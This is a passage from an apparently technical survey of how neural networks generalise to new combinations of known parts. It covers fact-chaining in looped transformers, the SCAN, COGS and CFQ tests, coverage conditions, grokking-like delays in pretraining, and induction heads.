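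Sharing weights does not guarantee generalisation. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two worlds of 500 entities each, with the same relions but no entities in common. Training included atomic facts from both worlds but inferred facts from only the first. A plain looped transformer reached 71.1 per cent accuracy on new chains in the first world, but only 8.3 per cent in the second. This test is harder than that of Kohli and colleagues, whose isolated facts involved entities that also appeared in training chains. Training also included only two inferred facts for each atomic fact in the first world.

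After the first pass, the network gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds. But the state that held the entity had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's input embedding, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The second pass therefore had to look up a familiar entity in an unfamiliar form. Fu and colleagues replaced about half of the state with the embedding of the network's top prediction. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent in both worlds without any further training, so the network had already learned the lookup but was getting the input in the wrong form.

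Fu and colleagues then built this conversion into a new design, DiscoLoop. Between passes, it adds a mixture of the embeddings of its likely answers to each state. Trained from scratch, it was nearly perfect in both worlds. During training, it also switched from memorising to combining facts. Early on, they could read the answers to training chains after a single pass, so the network had stored them whole. As accuracy on new chains jumped, those early answers disappeared, because the network now needed its second pass to complete the chain.

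### Grokking without the expected circuit

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a looped transformer that has grokked reasons differently from one that hasn't. They used the same 40,000 facts as Wang and colleagues, with 18 inferred facts for each ordinary one. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the right bridge entity in chains of isolated facts, but its answers to those chains became reliable only after about a million steps.

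A second network was trained on extra chains that paired each relevant isolated fact with an ordinary one, placing the isolated fact in the same role as in the test. Within 300,000 steps, it answered chains of two such facts correctly, and the bridge entity was readable in every correct case. This quick success is unsurprising, because the facts were no longer isolated. The more useful result is that both networks ended up with the same path through the bridge entity. He and colleagues conclude that this path forms early for ordinary facts and that grokking gradually extends it to the remaining facts.

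When the extra chains contained isolated facts in second place only, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the researchers could not find the bridge entity in the middle layers. They call this fake grokking. They searched with the logit lens, which Chang and colleagues warn can miss information that is not in the form of an output symbol. But there is other evidence that fake grokking differs from real grokking. When He and colleagues taught the networks 2,000 new facts, the fake-grokked network memorised them but could not combine them with old ones.

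Even the networks with the expected circuit could only partly use the new facts. They could quickly use a new fact when it came first and an old one came second. When the new fact came second, they found the bridge entity but gave the wrong answer, and improving took either another long period of training or many more examples. This is surprising in a network with shared weights, because the new fact should be available on both passes. The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found might explain it, but He and colleagues did not test this.

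### Rule or pattern

Pattern matching, as Chang and colleagues define it, could account for much of what the ordinary transformers learned. With enough training chains, a network can handle new combinations of ordinary facts by making substitutions such as "Malia's mother" for "Barack's wife". This method doesn't work when the chain's second fact appeared in training only by itself, and these networks fail on such chains.

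But the same networks also compute in two steps, and researchers can move the intermediate result from one question to another. So "rule" and "pattern" both describe this circuit. It applies a rule, but only to facts that training has stored where the circuit can use them. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) uses a stricter standard, and does not count a second lookup as general if it works only for entities that have already served as bridges.

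Chang and colleagues use a separate term, shared-operator generalisation, for reusing one computation in several positions. The looped networks that combine isolated facts are the best evidence for it here, because they could not get the answers by substitution alone.

The training data do not require this reuse. A network that copies only the facts it needs for training fits every example as well as one that can use any fact in either place. In an ordinary transformer, the general solution requires storing more facts, so the less general one is more efficient. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the network needs at most 78,000 stored facts to fit its training data, with isolated facts stored only once, but 80,000 to use every fact in both places. With shared weights, 40,000 are enough for both, so the most efficient solution is also the general one.

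## Testing new combinations of known parts

A network that can use a fact in one position but not in another fits an argument Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. Anyone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus". They argued that a mind working with symbols would naturally be systematic in this way, because it builds both sentences from the same parts with the same rule. In their view, a neural network might be systematic too, but someone could just as easily build one that handles only the first sentence, so even a network that handles both does not explain why people always do.

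The standard reply is that networks can represent structure in their own way. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed giving each role in a sentence a vector, multiplying it by the vector of the word that fills the role, and adding up the products. The same operation then finds the eater in either sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, but said that the symbols would then provide the explanation. Other defenders of networks pointed out that symbols alone don't guarantee general rules, since a programmer can write a symbolic rule that works only for octopuses. On this view, it matters which rules a system acquires, and experiments can test whether a network learns general ones through training.

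### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN. A network has to translate a command into a sequence of actions, so "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. A small grammar with 13 words produces all 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network and held back different commands in each experiment:

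| Commands left out of training | Best average accuracy on them in 2018 |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands got about 93 per cent of the rest right.

In the "jump" experiment, the training data often included "jump" by itself, and included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, but the network could not answer "jump twice" correctly. "Turn left" was easier because its action also appeared in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while the jump action appeared only in the answer to "jump". The network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of about 0.7, while the nearest command to "jump"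 had a similarity of 0.15.

Even the success with "turn left" was odd, since one network got the longer command "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. With long commands, part of the trouble was ending the output at the right point, since giving the best network the correct output length raised its accuracy from 21 to 60 per cent.

Accuracy rose gradually as a few longer "jump" commands were added to the training data. With eight of them, the network got 38 per cent of the others right, and with 32 it got 88 per cent. Lake and Baroni took this as evidence that the network had no rule for "twice", because a network with such a rule would not need new examples for each verb. They also conceded that the original test might be too opaque, since nothing in the data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. A convolutional network, which processes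 neighbouring words together, later averaged 69 per cent on the "jump" commands, so the near-total failure was not common to all networks. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was designed for.

### Repairing the early failures

Two later tests, COGS and CFQ, use more natural language. In COGS, a model must translate an English sentence into its logical form. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that early transformers scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35 per cent on new ones, though the test's notation turned out to cause some of the errors. In CFQ, a model must write database queries that answer questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" Its designers split the questions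 so that the same elements appear about equally often in training and test, but in combinations that differ as much as possible. *-CFQ* (2020) extended the test to larger training sets and found that more data helped, but new combinations stayed hard at every size.

Networks have since beaten these scores, which were partly a result of how researchers had trained them. Róbert Csordás and colleagues showed in 2021 that simple changes, such as training for longer and encoding the distance between words instead of their absolute positions, made transformers much better at such tests. Good and bad settings had produced nearly the same accuracy on familiar kinds of example, so anyone who used that accuracy to choose settings could easily miss the improvement. Relying on familiar examples had also hidden the late learning of grammar rules.

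The training data explain another part of the difficulty. Some COGS test sentences put a familiar word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other sentences do this with a familiar kind of phrase. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, but the test includes "The pizza in the oven burned". Transformers had done much worse on the phrases than on the words, and several researchers blamed the transformer's design. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) instead blame a lack of variety, since COGS has many nouns but few ways of building a noun phrase. They varied the number of ways to build each type of expression in more varied versions of COGS and in over a hundred variants of SCAN. More variety went with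 better generalisation, to the same degree for words and phrases.

Researchers disagree about whether the phrase tests are fair. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a fair training set should let a simple learner succeed by looking up each operation and its possible inputs in a table. The test with "the pizza in the oven" fails this standard, because that kind of phrase never appears as a subject in the training set. Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict. Their results support this view, since adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training set made networks better at the missing combination, even though it was still left out.

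In 2018, Lake and Baroni suggested another remedy: exposing a network to many learning problems with similar rules. They did this in 2023 by training a transformer on a long series of small invented grammars. In each exercise, the network received a few commands with their answers and had to answer new commands. Word meanings changed between exercises, so remembering old ones was useless. The network had to learn how to work out meanings from examples and combine them, and it came to generalise much as people did on similar puzzles. This is good evidence that an ordinary network can acquire a systematic procedure through gradient training. But the exercises rewarded that skill directly, and the network did not extend it to forms of generalisation it had not practised, such as producing much longer outputs.

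Pretrained language models have not made these tests trivial. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two models on each test, first to imitate the right answers and then with rewards for correct output. In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy after imitation and the second is the better result of two reward schemes:

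| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 12%, 23% | 18%, 23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69%, 72% | 78%, 79% |
| COGS | 81%, 84% | 82%, 83% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81%, 84% | 79%, 81% |

On SCAN, these models did little better than the best recurrent networks of 2018 on long sequences and worse on "turn left". The comparison favours the older networks, because the 2018 scores come from the best of 180 designs. Both language models date from 2024 and are small, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. High scores from those systems would also be hard to interpret, because SCAN has been public since 2018 and could be in their training data.

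### Which combinations reveal the rule

The choice of training combinations can matter more than their number. Suppose a café charges the price of the dish plus the price of the drink, and a learner sees only the totals for some orders. The table gives the total for every order, with A and B marking the orders in two possible training sets:

| | Water | Tea | Juice | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soup** | 5 (A, B) | 6 (A, B) | 7 | 9 |
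| **Pasta** | 8 (A) | 9 (A, B) | 10 (B) | 12 |
| **Curry** | 9 | 10 | 11 (A, B) | 13 (A, B) |
| **Pie** | 7 | 8 | 9 (A) | 11 (A, B) |

Set A's eight orders include every dish and drink twice, but they don't determine the total for every combination, even for a learner that adds the two prices. Soup could cost 4, pasta 7, water 1 and tea 2, or soup could cost 5, pasta 8, water 0 and tea 1. Both price lists fit all eight orders, but if juice costs 3, soup with juice costs 7 on the first list and 8 on the second.

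Set B has only seven orders, but one of them, pasta with juice, links the two halves of the menu, so every missing total can be worked out. For example, wine costs 2 more than juice, juice 1 more than tea, and tea 1 more than water, so pie with water must cost 7, which is 4 less than pie with wine.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, call this linking condition connected support, which means that no group of parts may appear only with one another. Set A meets only the weaker condition of compositional support, which requires every part to appear somewhere in training. In the tasks they study, if support is not connected, two different rules can produce the same training data, so no learner can be sure of finding the right one.

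Even with set B, a learner that doesn't assume prices add up could store the seven orders as a list and guess the rest. Coverage can make a rule recoverable from the data, but something else has to lead the network to it.

### What larger networks and more tasks can do

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether ordinary training generalises to new combinations of known parts as scale increases. They define a compositional task family as a set of tasks that a short procedure builds by combining K of M parts. Different choices of parts must give different tasks. The procedure's length must grow more slowly than exponentially with K, which excludes families in which every combination is its own arbitrary task.

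In their main family, which they call the hyperteacher, each part is a table of weights Θ. A task picks up to K of these tables, scales each by an amount z between 0.5 and 1, and adds them to make a small network:

f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx)

Here x is the input and Ω is a set of output weights shared by all tasks. With one input and one hidden unit, two parts might have weights of 4 and −1. If a task scales them by 0.5 and 1, the combined weight is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so an input of 3 gives the hidden unit an activity of 3. The learner is an ordinary multilayer perceptron that receives x and a description of the task, and must produce f(x) for combinations it has never trained on.

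Accuracy on new combinations improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. The improvement with size is encouraging because a larger network also has more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the held-out answers grew much more slowly than the total number of tasks. The form of the task description mattered surprisingly little. With 16 parts combined up to three at a time, the networks explained between 95 and 100 per cent of the variance whether they received a list of parts, a sentence or only some worked examples.

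In the same 16-part family, networks generalised worse when a combination of parts was missing in a way that broke compositional or connected support. Showing a few parts unusually often did not hurt generalisation, but showing a few very rarely did. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorise the few tasks in which a rare part appears.

They also prove that a compact general solution exists. For any number of parts M and any error ε above zero, a multilayer perceptron can reproduce the hyperteacher to within ε on a bounded range of inputs using

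O(1/√ε + M)

neurons, where O means "up to a constant factor" and the size of the hyperteacher's own layers is fixed. The network first adds up the scaled weight tables, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. It then multiplies the result by the input, using the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 and approximating each square with straight segments. With n equal segments between 0 and 1, the largest error in a square is 1/(4n²), so 50 segments bring it down to 0.0001.

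Going from 16 parts to 32 roughly doubles the M term but raises the number of possible trios from 560 to 4,960. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient relative to the compact solution as the family grows, much as it does when there are more inferred facts per atomic fact. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient training will find the compact solution, and Redhardt and colleagues leave that question open.

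Experiments with robots gave a similar result on coverage. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes 64 tasks, a quarter of which were enough to preserve the relevant pairings of parts. A robot trained on that quarter succeeded on 78.2 per cent of attempts at unseen tasks, compared with 78.6 per cent overall after training on all 64.

Results from image generators suggest that coverage matters beyond text and arithmetic. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), accuracy on new pairings of colour and shape rose from 38 to 100 per cent when the share of pairings in training rose from 25 to 75 per cent, with about the same number of images. But models still failed on new pairings of shape and number when training included 75 per cent of such pairings. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also found in *Does Data Scaling Lead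 to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that variety mattered more than the amount of data in vision models. The training objective matters too. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) found in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* that models predicting continuous values recombined features much better than models predicting discrete tokens.

### When coverage is not enough

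Pruthi and colleagues found a case in which good coverage in training did not help networks at all with new combinations. Their networks had often relied on equivalent sequences of operations, and this test removed those equivalences. They made six random substitution codes, each replacing every letter with another, and trained networks to apply the codes in a given order. Random codes are very unlikely to give the same result in two different orders. There are 720 ways to order all six codes, and the networks trained on a random four fifths of them, enough to include each code in every position and next to every other code.

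Networks trained only on final answers got none of the remaining orders right. They also scored zero on sequences of just two codes. Networks trained on the intermediate results as well were nearly perfect.

The researchers then added an operation that leaves the letters unchanged, and the networks trained only on final answers became nearly perfect as well. "Code 1, do nothing, code 2" has the same result as "do nothing, code 1, code 2", so a sequence that never appeared in training can still be equivalent to one that did. Sequences that match on only some inputs also inflate scores. When Pruthi and colleagues kept a sequence out of the test set only if it gave the same output as a training sequence on at least 95 per cent of inputs, networks got 84 per cent of the test sequences right. When they also kept out sequences that matched on as little as 1 per cent of inputs, accuracy fell to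 4 per cent.

A network's score therefore depends on both whether the list of operations is new and whether the whole function is new. The effect also appeared in a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, when it predicted the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning on other programs that did the same job improved its accuracy substantially, while fine-tuning on programs that did different jobs helped very little.

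Pruthi and colleagues also measured coverage on a continuous scale. For each position in a sequence, they compared how often each operation occurs there in training and in the test:

D = Σ p_test · ln(p_test / p_train)

D measures how much the share of sequences with each operation in a given position differs between training and testing. It is zero if the shares match. If two operations each come first in half the test sequences, but one comes first in 10 per cent of the training sequences and the other in 90 per cent, D is 0.51 for that position. Accuracy fell steadily as the average of D over all positions rose, even in networks that had trained on the intermediate results. Poor coverage reduced accuracy more when the data also contained equivalent sequences, which encourage shortcuts.

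Much longer training might raise the zero scores. The researchers stopped once training loss had levelled off, after 100 to 200 passes through the data, and 100 passes took only about 20,000 steps. The networks that learned to chain facts needed about 50 times as many steps to generalise as to fit their training examples. So these experiments show only that coverage is not enough for networks to generalise quickly.

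The contrast with the hyperteacher probably also reflects how the parts combine. The hyperteacher adds its parts together before a single further step, so each part directly affects the combined weights. With substitution codes, the second code acts on the letters produced by the first, which appear in neither the question nor the final answer. A network trained only on answers has to learn this intermediate step without being shown it.

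### Learning transitions that training left out

Hiding an intermediate result can also help a network. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, invented worlds in which actions lead from one state to another. One world has 1,024 states and two actions, left and right. Left leads from each state to a randomly chosen one, with no two states leading to the same place, and right undoes left. If left leads from state 2 to state 1, right leads from 1 back to 2. The researchers trained networks on 95 per cent of the transitions and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the training data.

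A four-layer transformer trained on single actions learned the transitions in its training data but did no better than chance on the others. Detkov and Thomson then trained on paths of two actions in two ways. In one, the network was given the middle state before predicting the final one. In the other, it was given only the starting state and the actions, and had to predict both the middle and final states.

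Accuracy on held-out transitions rose to at least 93 per cent when the middle state was hidden, but stayed at chance when it was visible. Both versions used the same paths, so two-action sequences alone were not enough for the network to generalise. Larger networks, larger worlds and training for up to 300,000 steps did not help the version with visible middle states generalise.

The successful network also generalised late. It had learned all the transitions in its training data by step 1,200 but did not reach 50 per cent accuracy on the held-out ones until about step 16,000. This is much like grokking in arithmetic, except that success here depended on changing what the network was trained to predict.

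Detkov and Thomson suggest that a visible middle state lets a network treat each step as a separate lookup, while a hidden one forces it to combine the actions, but they did not look inside the networks to check. By contrast, the networks of Pruthi and colleagues did far better when they trained on intermediate results, though they faced a different kind of test. A new order of substitution codes consists entirely of familiar steps, and intermediate results let the network take them one by one. In Detkov and Thomson's invented worlds, the missing item is a single step, which the network can work out only from how the actions relate to each other.

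The advantage of hidden states, seen in transformers with actions that undo each other, also appeared in recurrent networks and with two other rules. Under one rule, the order of two actions makes no difference, and under the other, one action has the same effect as two others in succession. Average accuracy on the three rules was 96 per cent. Networks trained with visible states gave the result of a different action from the same state in 64 per cent of their errors, although the training data contradicted this pattern almost everywhere.

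Some transitions take more than one round of inference. Suppose that the order of "forward" and "right" makes no difference. If forward then right leads from state 1 to 0 to 2, and right alone leads from 1 to 3, then forward must lead from 3 to 2. If one of those three transitions is itself missing from training, the network has to infer it first. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of rounds rose, and networks learned the deeper transitions later:

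| Rounds of inference | Accuracy after training on two-action paths | Step at which networks trained on four-action paths reached half their final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 26,000 |
| 2 | 49% | 50,000 |
| 3 | 15% | 102,000 |
| 4 | 5% | 236,000 |

Longer training paths helped, and with four actions the networks got 95 per cent of the two-round transitions right. The networks also seemed to build on their own earlier inferences. Only 3 per cent of their correct answers came before they had got right the other unseen transitions needed to derive them. Because deeper transitions come later anyway, Detkov and Thomson also shuffled transitions of the same depth, and the figure was then 11 per cent.

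The method carried over partly to images and language. In simulated rooms, networks predicted what an agent would see after a move. Hiding the middle view raised accuracy from 50 to 83 per cent where one move undid another, and from 51 to 93 per cent where the order of moves made no difference. Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned language models on family relationships among 512 renamed people. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" were almost unable to name unseen grandparents. Accuracy was 73 per cent when the training sentences omitted the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera".

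That second sentence nearly states the answer, because a network only has to learn that "parent's parent" means "grandparent". In an invented world with a similar rule, removing such paths for the held-out transitions cut accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent. So the shortcut helped a good deal, but the networks could still infer half of the transitions without it.

The method failed when relationships branched. A network could infer "child" from "parent" almost perfectly if every parent had one child. A 10 per cent chance of a second child reduced accuracy to 63 per cent, and a 75 per cent chance reduced it to 3 per cent or less. Networks also never learned to fill in missing transitions in worlds where repeating one action three, four or five times led back to the start, even though every missing transition followed from the ones they had seen. They still failed when the training paths were long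 enough to go all the way round.

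## Watching language models during pretraining

Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Grokking is hard to define in this setting. An arithmetic network trains on the same sums thousands of times while the experimenter holds others back. A language model usually trains on each text about once, so its loss on the next batch already measures how well it predicts unseen text. That loss averages over spelling, grammar, facts and everything else, so it can look flat while one ability improves. Nobody divides the text into training and held-out examples of a particular skill, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as fitted and what counts as unseen, then compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training.

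### Sorting test sentences by what the model has read

Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute for the missing held-out set. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 2,000. They tested the checkpoints on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

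The researchers picked out a critical phrase from each sentence, the shortest stretch that contains the difference and the context needed to judge it. Here the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either one appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed, and otherwise as unexposed. The lag is the number of steps between the first checkpoint with 80 per cent accuracy on the exposed pairs and the first with 80 per cent on the unexposed pairs:

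Δt = t_unexposed(80%) − t_exposed(80%)

Two groups of sentences can differ by chance, especially if one is small. Muckatira and colleagues therefore split each set of pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and measured the lag each time. If c of the random splits had a lag at least as long as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/1,001. One real lag of 100 steps had a p-value of 0.087, which means that 86 random splits matched or beat it, so it missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. The results for three runs of the 60-million model were:

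| Phenomenon | Exposed and unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (steps) | Significant runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set ("this sketch") | 873, 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 883, 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, verb differs ("Paula references") | 383, 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, subject differs ("students perform") | 476, 524 | 300, 900, – | 2 of 2 |
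| Irregular past forms ("the mushroom went bad") | 234, 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences with "there" ("there is soon to be") | 254, 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

The missing entry is for a run in which accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80 per cent. Five of the six phenomena had a significant lag in at least two runs, and the other two model sizes generally showed lags too. The smallest model reached 80 per cent sooner than the largest on most phenomena, but it also trained at twice the learning rate, so size may not be the reason.

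Muckatira and colleagues call this an analogue of grokking, though it differs from the original in important ways. An accuracy of 80 per cent is not a near-perfect fit, and the training loss was still falling, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000. The change was also fairly gradual. On the first set of determiners and nouns, the average log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one rose from −2.34 at step 200 to 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at step 2,000.

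### Changes inside the models

The researchers also measured code length, the number of bits needed to encode a phrase using the model's predictions. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. For most phenomena, the code length of the unexposed grammatical phrases fell substantially before accuracy on them reached 80 per cent and changed little afterwards. Muckatira and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was learning the grammatical pattern during that time. But the loss on all text followed a similar course. About three quarters of its fall between steps 100 and 2,000 had happened by step 600. Shorter codes are therefore weak evidence that the model was learning grammar in particular.

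Next, they subtracted the model's internal state for each ungrammatical sentence from its state for the grammatical one. They averaged these differences over the exposed pairs to get a direction, then checked whether it also separated the unexposed sentences. Separation improved clearly for three of the five phenomena and was good from early on for irregular past forms. It stayed near chance for the agreement pairs whose subjects differ, even though the model learned to get about 80 per cent of those right, so this direction must have missed whatever the model was using. The effective rank of the differences rose after the lag, whereas the effective rank of the embedding fell in Truong's arithmetic networks.

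Attention changed in a few heads. In the sentence about Raymond, one head at first attended mostly from "sketch" to "Raymond", and later attended more to "this", which determines whether the noun should be singular. For each phenomenon, Muckatira and colleagues had picked whichever of 64 heads showed the largest increase, so some increase was bound to appear. They did not switch off any heads to see whether accuracy fell.

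### Rare phrases and near-matches

The six phenomena were selected from BLiMP's 67. The models learned 19 of the others too early to study and never reached 80 per cent on 27. Another six depended on the whole sentence, so they had no short critical phrase. The last nine had fewer than 100 exposed pairs or never reached 80 per cent on the unexposed ones. None of these criteria required the models to learn the exposed pairs first, so the selection did not guarantee the result. But because the selection was so narrow, five out of six does not show how often grammar is learned with a delay.

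Word frequency is a more serious problem. A phrase is more likely to turn up in 200 million tokens if its words are common, and models learn common words sooner. The random splits match the sizes of the groups but not the frequency of their words, so a lag could appear even if reading the exact phrase made no difference. The definition of exposure adds to this worry. It covers all 2,000 steps, so a model can get an "exposed" pair right before it has read the phrase. It also counts the ungrammatical phrase, and "student perform" occurs in grammatical sentences such as "How did the student perform?" Comparing phrases with equally common words would be a much better test.

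A model that never read "this sketch" may well have read near-matches such as "this rough sketch" or "this drawing". These should make the unexposed pairs easier and shorten the lag, so they are unlikely to have caused it. But they limit what later success on those pairs proves, because the grammar itself was not new to the model. These tests also do not distinguish the two rules in the structural grokking experiments, because in a phrase like "Paula references" the subject is also the nearest noun.

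### A model with seven billion weights

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a much larger mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues compared ten evenly spaced checkpoints on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and a specialised scientific subject. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. They acknowledge that this can happen before the model has read the text, so "memorised" may just mean the text is easy to predict.

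The model did not go from memorising to generalising at a single moment. Accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many of the sampled texts, and the rise came after more memorisation in mathematics and code than in the other subjects. Li and colleagues then grouped the texts by when the model memorised them, grouped the test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off. They call this local grokking.

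Muckatira and colleagues object that this definition relies on training loss alone, with no validation split. They also point out that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone. This objection holds even though the fine-tuning was light and taught the model to follow instructions. The grouping is also a problem, because even if questions went from wrong to right at random times, the group that did so at the seventh checkpoint would show a sudden jump there.

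Li and colleagues also found that after the model had memorised a group of texts, the routes those texts took through the experts became more alike, as if the model were handling them with shared procedures. The average difference between routes had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with test accuracy, depending on the subject, while training loss was a poor guide to accuracy. These figures come from fewer than ten checkpoints, because they left out those before accuracy began its sustained rise. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same few checkpoints will be strongly correlated, so this is only weak evidence that shared routes improve accuracy.

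### Learning to copy

Copying is easier to test, because random strings of tokens almost certainly don't appear in the training text. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained a model with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens. They gave it 50 random strings, repeated the beginning of one and checked whether the model continued it correctly. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. With dropout, the surge came at 10 billion.

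This is a late improvement on an out-of-distribution test. Lv and colleagues agree that you can't tell from training loss when a model has finished learning to copy, so they also measured how much seeing the preceding text helped the model predict ordinary text. That benefit stopped growing after about 1.85 billion tokens of training, so the model could use repetition in familiar text long before it could copy random strings reliably.

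Such a delay can occur without repeated training data. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on new sequences at every step, each containing a repeated segment among random symbols. The network first learned which symbols were common, which lowered its error on familiar data but not on sequences in which all symbols were equally common and the repeats were longer. Later it learned to copy, and its error fell on both. Because no sequence appeared twice, the network could not have memorised particular sequences in the first phase, and the shortcut it later abandoned was based on symbol frequency. When the repeated segments came from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the network did not learn the general rule within 20,000 steps.

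### Induction heads

A transformer copies with induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again:

1. A head in an earlier layer has marked each word with the one before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
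2. The induction head looks for a word that followed "Mrs", finds "Dursley" and raises its logit.

The same procedure works for any two tokens, including random ones, so it is a general rule and not a table of common phrases.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text in the same input, by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The same changes appeared in dozens of models of different sizes, but not in models with one layer, which cannot combine two heads to form an induction head. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at predicting later mentions of "the Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley"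 instead.

Small artificial tasks can't show that a model will find a copying rule in ordinary text, which nobody wrote to teach copying. In language models, induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, but this timing does not establish that the heads cause in-context learning in general. Olsson and colleagues suggest that both changes could depend on something else, such as the layers learning to work together. They therefore changed the design so that each head could look up a word by the one before it, without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it sooner. Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence is mostly correlational.

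The timing depends on how researchers train the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of updates before the heads begin to form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of sequences should reduce the updates needed to about 2,170 but increase the tokens needed to 71 million. Lv and colleagues had concluded that only the number of updates matters, because their models learned to copy after about 38,000 updates at each of three batch sizes. But they measured when models learned to copy, not when induction heads began to form. The formula implies that the heads began to form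 in their main model within its first billion tokens, long before it copied random strings well.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many training passages contained repeated word pairs. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and none emerged when only 30 per cent of passages contained repetition. This is good evidence that repetition in the text drives their formation.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used a similar idea to test whether other kinds of in-context learning depend on copying. They trained a billion-weight model but ignored its errors on the 32 per cent of tokens that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier pair. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random tokens correctly 13 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random made almost no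 difference, so the model copied poorly because of which tokens they ignored, not how many.

Induction heads no longer formed suddenly, but the model still learned tasks that copying can't solve, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". When the examples in the prompt did not contain the answer, it averaged 22 per cent over 34 tasks, compared with 15 per cent for the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues also repeated the 50th-versus-500th-token comparison using only tokens that copying could not predict. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden change, so the original measure had mostly tracked copying.

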